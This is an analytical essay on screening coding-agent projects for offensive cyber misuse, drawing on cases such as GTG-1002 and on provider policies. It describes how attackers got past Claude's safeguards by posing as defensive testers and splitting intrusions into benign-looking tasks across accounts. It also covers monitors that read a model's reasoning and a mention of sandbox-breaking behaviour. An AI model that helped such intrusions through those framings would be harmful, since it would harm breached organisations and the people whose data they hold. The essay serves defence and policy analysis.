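# Screening Multi-Step Coding-Agent Projects for Offensive Cyber Use

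## How coding agents work and how attackers have used them

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop that reads files, writes code and executes commands to finish a software task. Anthropic sells one called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells one called Codex. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features and maintain running systems, and a single task can take an agent hours or, with pauses, days. Attackers use the same products to find weaknesses in other people's computers, break in and steal data.

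A company that provides a coding agent can use a screen, an automated check for offensive cyber use that research papers usually call a monitor. But most steps in an intrusion are things that programmers and security staff do every day, so someone who reads one request at a time may find nothing to object to. This raises the question of whether providers should check whole projects, and how they could.

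### The agent loop

Suppose a developer types the prompt "the login test is failing, fix it". The agent program, which typically runs on the developer's machine, sends the prompt to the model on the provider's servers, along with standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as reading a file or running a command. The model produces reasoning about what to do first, then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, in this case to run the login test. The agent program runs the test, adds the resulting error message to the record of the conversation, and sends the longer record back to the model. The model then produces more reasoning and another tool call. Over the next few rounds, it requests to open the file mentioned in the error message, change a line, and run the test again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call, or when the developer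 interrupts.

One sentence from a person can thus start hundreds of steps, and the prompts may be a small part of the record. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software, lets a user give an agent tools beyond those for files and commands, such as a web browser, a database or a network scanner. One agent can also assign work to several others.

OALABS, a group of security researchers, recovered more than 1,000 records of this kind from a server that an attacker had used. According to its report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the records contained the attacker's prompts, the tools, the model's reasoning and any policy violations.

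A session is one continuous run of an agent, including its prompts, actions and tool results. A project is a body of code and the sessions used to build it. For example, a developer who spends two weeks on a payments app may use forty sessions for that one project. A campaign is a set of sessions or accounts used toward one harmful goal, and it may involve one project, many projects or hardly any code. A new session normally starts with an empty record, so any continuity comes from notes and files left by earlier sessions or from other software on the user's side.

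### Dual use

Work is dual use when it serves both attackers and defenders. An administrator has an agent list every machine and service her company exposes to the internet, and an intruder begins the same way. An engineer who receives a report of a flaw writes a short program to prove that it can be exploited, because developers tend to put off fixing flaws that look theoretical. The same program works against anyone who has not yet applied the fix. After a password leak, security staff and thieves both test which passwords still open an account.

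The standard tools also have both legitimate and criminal uses. Sawers (2026), in *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*, gives the examples of Nmap and Cobalt Strike. Nmap is a network scanner used by criminals and by penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report how they did it. Cobalt Strike is a product for authorised attack exercises that ransomware groups have repurposed for years. The legitimate and criminal uses differ in whether the system's owner agreed and in what happens to the findings afterwards, neither of which is visible in the command.

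A screen can therefore miss harmful cases or flag benign ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags. Where attackers and defenders type the same commands, a screen based only on those commands can't raise recall without also raising the false positive rate.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers were using Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

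Anthropic labelled the group behind the attacks GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, gave the reasons in testimony to Congress that December, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The group hid its traffic through a network that pointed to China, its targets matched known Chinese interests, and its operators kept Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks that many security teams use as a reference, describes the link slightly more cautiously as a "likely China nexus". A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question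 whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

The attackers had written a framework of ordinary software around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the framework assigned tasks to instances of the agent. These instances surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and wrote a report. A person read the report and decided whether to go ahead. If they approved, the agent broke in, gathered credentials and used them to reach other machines, searched databases, and sorted what it found by intelligence value. The agent kept notes throughout, so operators could resume an interrupted operation days later or hand it to someone else.

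People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying them to breaking in, approved the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. Sawers puts the number of these decisions at four to six in the whole campaign. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence the company describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Graham made a preliminary comparison of the operation to a team of ten under a single manager.

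Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. The story was plausible because nearly all the tools were open-source programs that real testers also run, and because the framework split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also spread the tasks over many accounts, with separate instances of the model working on different pieces and targets. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that such pieces often seem benign and only "form a pattern of malicious behavior" when someone puts them together.

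Anthropic detected the attack after the intrusions had begun. It ran several detection systems, including classifiers (models that assign activity to a category such as harmful or benign) and rules like those antivirus analysts write to recognise malware. One of these systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, but Graham did not say which one. The company's report attributes the alarm to the sustained nature of the attack, so the volume and persistence of the activity seem to have mattered more than any single request. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, using Claude to work through the mass of data, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and authorities. Anthropic did not explain how they established that the accounts were connected. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began to prototype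 early detection for autonomous attacks.

### What outsiders disputed

The report had a mixed reception, and one complaint was about evidence. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attacking machines, so that other organisations can search their own logs for the same attacker. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published none, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same criticism. Graham later testified that the company had taken steps to share indicators with partners, including other AI developers, but everyone else had to take the account on trust. The figures that later publications repeat, including the 80 to 90%, come only from Anthropic.

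The figure itself drew the sharpest doubts. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, describes the operation as "a hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions. She thinks existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Anthropic's main evidence for autonomy is that the operation made several requests a second at its peak. This shows that nobody was typing the requests, but not how much the model decided, because the attackers' own framework kept track of each attack and moved it from phase to phase. Some of the agent's apparent autonomy was probably conventional automation. The disagreement is also partly about whether to count work done or decisions made, since a person who makes five decisions in a campaign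 does very little of the work but may still direct all of it.

Others found the operation unimpressive. Murray suggested that Claude's errors might explain the low success rate, since it repeatedly reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, and the operators had to check everything. Beaumont remarked that the attackers "aren't inventing something new", and Graham likewise told Congress that the campaign involved no fundamentally new techniques. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial in the same Live Science article but was worried by the orchestration.

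The exact percentage matters less for screening than for the headlines. Even if the agent did only half of the work, the provider had much the same problem, because a campaign had passed through its service in pieces that looked like security testing.

### Cases from 2026

The evidence is better now, partly because some of it comes from outside the AI companies. OALABS took its logs from a compromised server on which the attacker had installed both Claude Code and Codex. The logs and other files document breaches of at least 14 companies. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the attacker easily got past most of the agents' guardrails and often supplied only vague prompts, leaving Claude to research exposed services, identify possible vulnerabilities and write the code. Unlike GTG-1002, a well-resourced group with its own framework,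 this attacker did not need to know very much. The logs also bear on the argument about autonomy, because outside researchers could read the prompts and see how much the attacker had left unspecified.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it includes indicators of compromise for several of them. It reports the GTG-1002 way of working in every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. The case most relevant to screening projects is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. A large part of the work was software engineering. With Claude's help, the activist built a search engine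 with data import, ranking logic and tests, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen personal data, so that anyone could look up people connected with a political movement by name. Many of the sessions needed to build such a tool could pass for the work of a developer at a data company. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that paying customers' programs use to access the model, so the activity appeared under the customers' names.

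GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two computer science undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Its campaign shows how extensively attackers have carried work over from one session to the next. The group kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions on file so that each session resumed where the campaign had stopped. It used shared tools to run separate lines of work in parallel, looking for flaws in security products, surveying foreign government networks and writing malware.

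Nobody outside the providers can say how common any of this is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five had misused Claude Code. The share that scored as medium risk or higher on Anthropic's own scale rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although the researchers note that better detection may account for some of the rise. Because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, it can't be used to estimate recall. The study's most useful result is that GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score, differed from other accounts in how it chained attack techniques together. A count of suspicious techniques would not have picked it out, because it used 30, and although the median account used 16, several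 low-risk accounts used more than 30.

A single provider may see only part of an attack if the attackers also use another company's models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mention a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used Claude together with OpenAI's GPT models. Cases have continued since then. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reported a campaign that reached the administration panels of 429 websites and took the records from four organisations.

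Coding agents can be dangerous even when people direct them closely. In the cases from Anthropic's September report, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. Screening only for activity at machine speed would have missed those operations. The operations in the report ran on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards.

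## Whether to screen at all

The cases from 2025 and 2026 do not settle whether a provider should screen its coding agent, because attackers also use search engines, rented servers and Nmap, and few people think Nmap's developers should monitor what it scans. Supporters of screening argue that the provider can see an attack in a way nobody else can, and that models are now good enough at breaking into networks for this to matter. Opponents expect that attackers will switch to other tools and that screening will delay defenders.

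### What the provider sees

While an intrusion is under way, the target sees at most its effects, such as a burst of failed logins or a server sending out more data than usual. Police and outside investigators normally arrive later. The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own servers, has the full record of the session as it happens, often including the target's name. Anthropic could warn the organisations that GTG-1002 had attacked because it held these records, and such a warning is useful even if the attacker switches to another company the next day.

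The provider can't see whether the system's owner agreed to the attack, but the target's security staff can find out with a phone call. One could therefore leave detection to the targets. This idea has some support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defence. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency finds attacks run by AI agents noisy and easy to detect, although it warns that later tools may be stealthier. But many organisations have nobody watching their logs at night, so even a noisy attack could go unnoticed.

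A provider could test how often it detects attacks that victims have missed by asking each victim it warns whether they had already noticed the attack, and publishing the count. If most had, the argument for screening based on the provider's special position would be much weaker.

### What the models can do unaided

Screening would matter little if models were poor at intrusion, and until the spring of 2026 there was a fair case that they were. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range in which AISI had planted a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that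 two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest range in every run they completed.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, the NCSC reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI says more time or different prompting might have helped it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and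 built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its cyber ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, although they had no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users.

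Switching off the safeguards was the right choice, because it shows what they have to hold back, though not how well they do so. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit, because it meant AISI's range didn't test whether the model could evade detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that this was the least improved of three skills. The model scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its score rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The setup error also matters, because getting in from outside is a separate problem from moving around once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

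Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's baseline security standards. The agency does not consider it proven that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI describes its own findings as a lower bound.

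OpenAI had already acted on a similar judgement. Its internal rules set a "Critical" threshold for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra met this threshold. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and put monitors on every internal agentic use of the model, including training runs. These monitors read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security team to interrupt it. Because they are partly meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, they don't prove that customers need screening, but it would be odd for a company to monitor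 its own engineers this closely and not monitor customers at all.

A criminal can easily afford the median price of $168, but screening could help because an attack that takes a model 15 hours leaves time to notice and stop it.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

The strongest objection to screening is that it displaces attacks rather than preventing them. A blocked attacker can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing its use, or buy access to a hosted model from an illegal reseller.

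There is evidence that attackers have such options and use them. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers are combining "agentic offensive frameworks" with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs that connect a model to hacking tools, and their developers meant them for red teams, the security staff who play the attacker in exercises. Artex, the framework drawing most attention, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The agency published no count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unknown. But as recently as 3 November its officials were saying that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being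 found.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference the same month that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and these have "worked well enough". In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without saying which services to examine or how. Within ninety minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, an old kind of vulnerability that lets an outsider pass commands to a database. If the agent ran on a downloaded model, no screen at Anthropic or OpenAI would have seen the attack. The newest open models also have weak safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The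 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Resold access is a weaker example of displacement than it seems, because a reseller of a hosted model still sends its customers' requests to the provider's servers. The provider no longer knows who is making each request, and one account may carry traffic from many people. This defeats identity checks and makes bans less useful, but screening the activity itself can still detect offensive use.

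How much open-weight models matter to this decision depends largely on how far they lag behind closed ones. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber work. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI tested the models on simulated networks and on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, at four levels of difficulty, then looked for the closed model with a similar score. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and on the networks it matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025). At the start of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

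A lag in months can mislead, because progress is uneven. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched models from before those jumps. On simulated networks, it matched a model from a time when no released model had finished even The Last Ones. An attacker who switched from the best closed model to the best open one that summer lost more capability than a lag of "four to seven months" suggests.

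Attackers' behaviour also counts against the simplest version of the displacement argument. Open models were free to download throughout 2026, yet the intruder whose server OALABS examined had installed Claude Code and Codex, and GTG-50029 relied on stolen keys to Anthropic's service. Attackers would have little reason to steal access if free models served them equally well. Convenience may explain part of this, since running a large model takes expensive hardware, but having to use a less convenient model would still make some attackers slower or less ambitious.

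A rough formula shows how the unknowns combine. Suppose that a screen catches a share *r* of campaigns before they do damage, that a share *g* of the attackers it catches give up, and that the rest move to an open-weight model and do less damage by a share *d*. If all campaigns would have been equally harmful, the screen prevents

*r* × (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *d*)

of the total damage. If nobody gives up and the open models are just as good, *g* and *d* are both zero, and even a perfect screen prevents nothing. If the screen catches 80%, a fifth of those attackers give up and the others do 30% less damage, it prevents about 35%. These inputs are invented. AISI's comparisons give some idea of *d*, but only for attacks that need a strong model. For the Argentine kind, *d* is probably close to zero.

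No provider has published a figure for *g*, although providers are in the best position to estimate it. They could check whether a banned account's targets, files and working notes reappear under a new account, and compare results with other providers. Investigators who recover an attacker's server could record which models the attacker tried and in what order. The objection would be very strong if they kept finding campaigns that began on a hosted agent, met a refusal and finished on an open model, and much weaker if they found target lists that the attacker had abandoned after a ban.

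On present evidence, displacement limits what screening can achieve but doesn't make it pointless. The benefit is largest for the newest models and shrinks as open models catch up. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects comparable capability in open models at some point that year. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities.

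### The comparison with Nmap and Metasploit

Critics can also argue that, for consistency, people who ask an agent to run Nmap shouldn't be watched, since nobody watches people who run it themselves. Nmap's makers don't inspect what people do with it, and neither do the makers of Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits that both testers and criminals use. Metasploit runs on the user's machine, and its makers never learn whom it was used against. Most security professionals accept this because defenders need to try the attacks on their own systems and serious criminals would write the tools anyway.

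Unlike Nmap's makers, a hosted provider can see what its users do. That ability is a weak reason to screen, since hardly anyone thinks a telephone company should listen to calls just because it can.

A better reply is that a coding agent does work that Nmap leaves to the user. Nmap returns a list of machines and open services, and the user has to know what to do with it. A coding agent reads the list, picks the promising entry, writes a tool if none exists and tries again when it fails. The attacker in the Argentine case supplied a target and a goal. In this respect a provider is more like a penetration-testing firm than a toolmaker, and such a firm asks for the owner's written permission before it touches anything. A company with millions of users can't do that for each job, but it can screen instead, which takes less work and is much less reliable.

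How well the reply works depends on how much skill the model replaces, and the evidence on that conflicts. In AISI's test, the models needed no human skill. But the NCSC said that in the attacks it has seen, the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get, and that the gain was in speed, persistence and cost. Researchers could settle much of this with a trial in which novices and experienced testers attack the same range, some with an agent and some with only the standard tools. The comparison with Nmap holds up fairly well if the agent mainly saves experts time, but it breaks down if the agent lets novices succeed where they would otherwise have failed.

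### Delays for defenders

Defenders are busier than ever. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, points out that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand in one month. The agency wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, so an engineer who spends an hour arguing with a coding agent's refusal loses time needed for patching.

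Screening also burdens defenders more than attackers. A criminal who meets a refusal can buy a stolen key, while a hospital's security team may need weeks of approvals before it can use a different model. A clumsy screen would widen an existing gap. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was warning in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can.

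How much screening hinders defenders depends on what they ask for. Most patching consists of reading a notice, changing some code, running tests and installing the result, and a competent screen should not block any of it. Screening interferes with defensive work when someone wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable or check whether a patch blocks the attack. Providers can relax the rules for people whose identity and work they have verified, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak programme. This suits large security teams better than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library and has just received dozens of bug reports.

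A screen also doesn't have to stop everything it flags, and how much a false alarm disrupts work depends heavily on what happens next. Providers could measure the overall burden by comparing how long similar teams take to fix a reported flaw with the screen on and off. Without such figures, claims that screening cripples defenders or that they barely notice it are guesses.

### Doing less, or something else

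A provider could screen only the most dangerous work, rather than all of it or none. The displacement argument supports this. If an attacker can already get a given kind of help from an open model, blocking it gains little, so the provider should concentrate on what only its best models can do. It can vary its screening by model or by customer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes varying it by customer. The company refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and its monitoring of high-risk users takes in more context.

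The difficulty with this position is that most of the harm so far has come from ordinary techniques. The operations in Anthropic's September report used its less capable models, and the NCSC saw no new weaknesses in the attacks it examined. A provider also has to read some of each project to tell which ones are dangerous. At most, this position can probably reduce screening to a light check of everything and a closer reading of a small part. Deciding where to draw the line would require providers to publish which of their models attackers used and whether an open model of the same date could have done the job.

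A provider could instead act only after the fact, closing accounts, warning victims and passing evidence to the police. Investigators would then have the whole record, and no engineer's work would be interrupted by a mistaken block. This is close to what happened with GTG-1002, but a delay of up to two weeks before anyone investigates looks long now. In two weeks, GPT-6.2 Astra working at its median speed could compromise about twenty networks like Zero Energy, one after another. Real networks have defenders and would take longer, but stolen data can't be returned. Reviewing afterwards also means keeping and reading the same records, so users would avoid the interruptions but not the scrutiny. It makes most sense for slow campaigns and ambiguous projects. A provider could find out how many of its cases fit that description by working out how much damage was done before a reader could first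 have recognised the attack.

The remaining option is to restrict the capability. If a dangerous model is available only to selected partners, the provider has far fewer unknown users to monitor. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to Mythos for security work. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* reports that the US government imposed a blunter restriction, effectively barring Anthropic from offering Claude Fable 5 to users outside the country, and that the company withdrew the model entirely. Defenders, like all other users, lost the model for several weeks, until Anthropic restored access on 1 July 2026. Withholding only the dangerous part is hard because skill at hacking largely comes with skill at programming. OpenAI saw both improve together in Astra.

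A provider can also train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher refusal rate makes every later check easier, but the model can still help with an attack presented as an authorised test, as Claude did for GTG-1002.

Restricting access works best while the capability is rare, so, like screening, it becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up. It also doesn't remove the need to monitor the people who are given access. Thesis9 notes that OpenAI still monitors the approved security users who receive the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

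## Deciding which security work to forbid, restrict or allow

A provider has to write down what counts as offensive use before its engineers can build a screen. A classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or benign, and without a shared rule two people will label the same request differently. Testers need the rule too, because they can't count the harmful cases a screen missed until they agree on which cases were harmful.

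Some screens apply their written rules almost directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring model that decides which part of the company's written taxonomy, if any, a response falls under. OpenAI concedes that experts may still disagree about edge cases, and that training labelers reduces the ambiguity but does not eliminate it.

A provider's screen can also block work that its rules for customers allow. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out what customers may not do, and it notes that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The screen may therefore block an honest tester who has broken no rule.

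### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it published the rule behind its cyber classifiers, which sorts security work into four categories.

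| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding from security software; moving stolen data off its owner's machines | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; getting in with guessed or stolen passwords; spreading from one machine to others; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
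| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; fixing known vulnerabilities; reading logs; responding to incidents; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

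The Hacker News (2026) reported at Fable 5's launch that a request blocked by a classifier goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the user is told about the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the switch doesn't provide a way to get ransomware written, but a programmer who trips the classifier by accident will usually still get an answer.

Anthropic regards all security skills as dual use, including the prohibited ones. It decides whether to prohibit an activity by comparing how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Ransomware is an easy case because defenders have little use for a working copy. But Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the other things on the list. Red teams, for instance, hide from security software to test whether it detects them. The comparison alone doesn't settle such cases, and Anthropic prohibits this one because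 the potential harm is high and real attackers do it often.

The comparison can be written out. Suppose that a share *p* of the people asking for some kind of help are attackers, that helping an attacker does harm *h*, and that helping a defender does good *b*. Blocking everyone is better than helping everyone when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Anthropic's test is about the harm from helping an attacker (*h*) and the benefit from helping a legitimate user (*b*), but the share of users who are attackers (*p*) matters just as much. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 500 times *b*. If one user in a hundred is an attacker, the expected harm is about five times the expected benefit, and the provider should block the work. If identity checks reduce that share to one in a thousand, the expected harm is about half the expected benefit, and the provider should help. This is the case for opening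 high-risk work to verified users. Where *b* is close to zero, as with ransomware, no realistic identity check would lower *p* enough to justify helping.

Anthropic has since changed what it denies to verified users. An earlier version of its rules for other models, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, kept the whole prohibited category blocked for every user, verified or not. In October 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three levels of access and a list of activities banned at all of them: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The list is not exhaustive, but it consists mostly of effects and purposes, whereas the July list consisted largely of techniques. The level for red teams now covers developing offensive tools and imitating known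 attackers, which seems to require some of the techniques that Anthropic prohibited in July.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Looking for vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify, because software owners must do it to fix flaws, but an attacker needs to find only one. Under Anthropic's July rule, Fable 5 was supposed to block the discovery of "high-uplift" vulnerabilities, meaning those that other widely available models could not easily find, and allow the rest. It blocked automated exploit writing in both cases, since attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or the patch.

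The reasoning is that attackers could get whatever help a rival's model offers without Fable, so *h* should include only the harm that Fable adds. One could say the same of *b*, because a defender could also use the rival's model. The July rule makes sense only if attackers switch models more easily than defenders do, which is probably true because attackers don't have to wait for anyone's approval.

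What a rule of this kind forbids changes as competing tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a model's safeguards had failed then and the model had found the flaw before anyone else, the failure would have been serious. The same failure today would give an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

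Anthropic had already applied this reasoning to a real case. Someone had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit for one of them. Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

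That comparison was possible because the vulnerabilities were already known. A screen has to decide while the agent is still searching, before anyone knows what it will find or whether another model would have found it. The rule also lets the least careful competitor set the standard. If open-weight models continue to lag by as much as AISI estimated, many of the vulnerabilities that only Fable can find this winter will count as low risk by next summer, even if the software's owners haven't fixed them.

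Anthropic soon replaced the rule with one that is easier to apply. SecurityWeek reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was allowed to search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in binaries, the compiled files that computers run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 extended this rule to Fable on 1 September, at every level of access. Anthropic reasons that people who search source code are more often defenders, and that attackers often lack the source and have to work from the binary. A screen can usually detect whether an agent is reading source code or a binary, but it can't look up what every other model would have found.

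Tests in the same document suggest why Anthropic could make the change. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials on open-source projects, and Opus 5, which was already on general sale, found one in 79.4%. Blocking Fable from finding flaws in source code would therefore have held back little that Opus 5 didn't already offer. Blocking exploits held back much more, because Mythos 5.1 turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 did so in 131.

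The gap in bug finding may have reopened since. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that an unnamed security firm tested Mythos 5.2 and found that one in six of its confirmed bugs had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. Those bugs are high-uplift finds by the July definition. Fable 5.2, released with Mythos 5.2 in November, still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. If it also keeps the September rule, anyone with the source code can now use it to look for such bugs.

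Anyone can download the source code for the Linux kernel and much of the software that runs websites, so the new rule does little to separate attackers from defenders there. The rule also hinders people who have good reasons for working only from the binary, such as a hospital that wants to check a device whose maker won't share its code. Anthropic accepts that its filters will block some such innocent work. Because taking malware apart still counts as benign, a screen must also distinguish analyzing a binary to learn what it does from analyzing it to find vulnerabilities.

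### Where OpenAI draws its lines

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, divides security work into three categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly support an attack. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning, and using offensive frameworks against hardened systems. Harmful actions enable unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems. They include working malware, the theft of passwords or data, and chained exploitation, which combines several flaws to get further than any one would allow.

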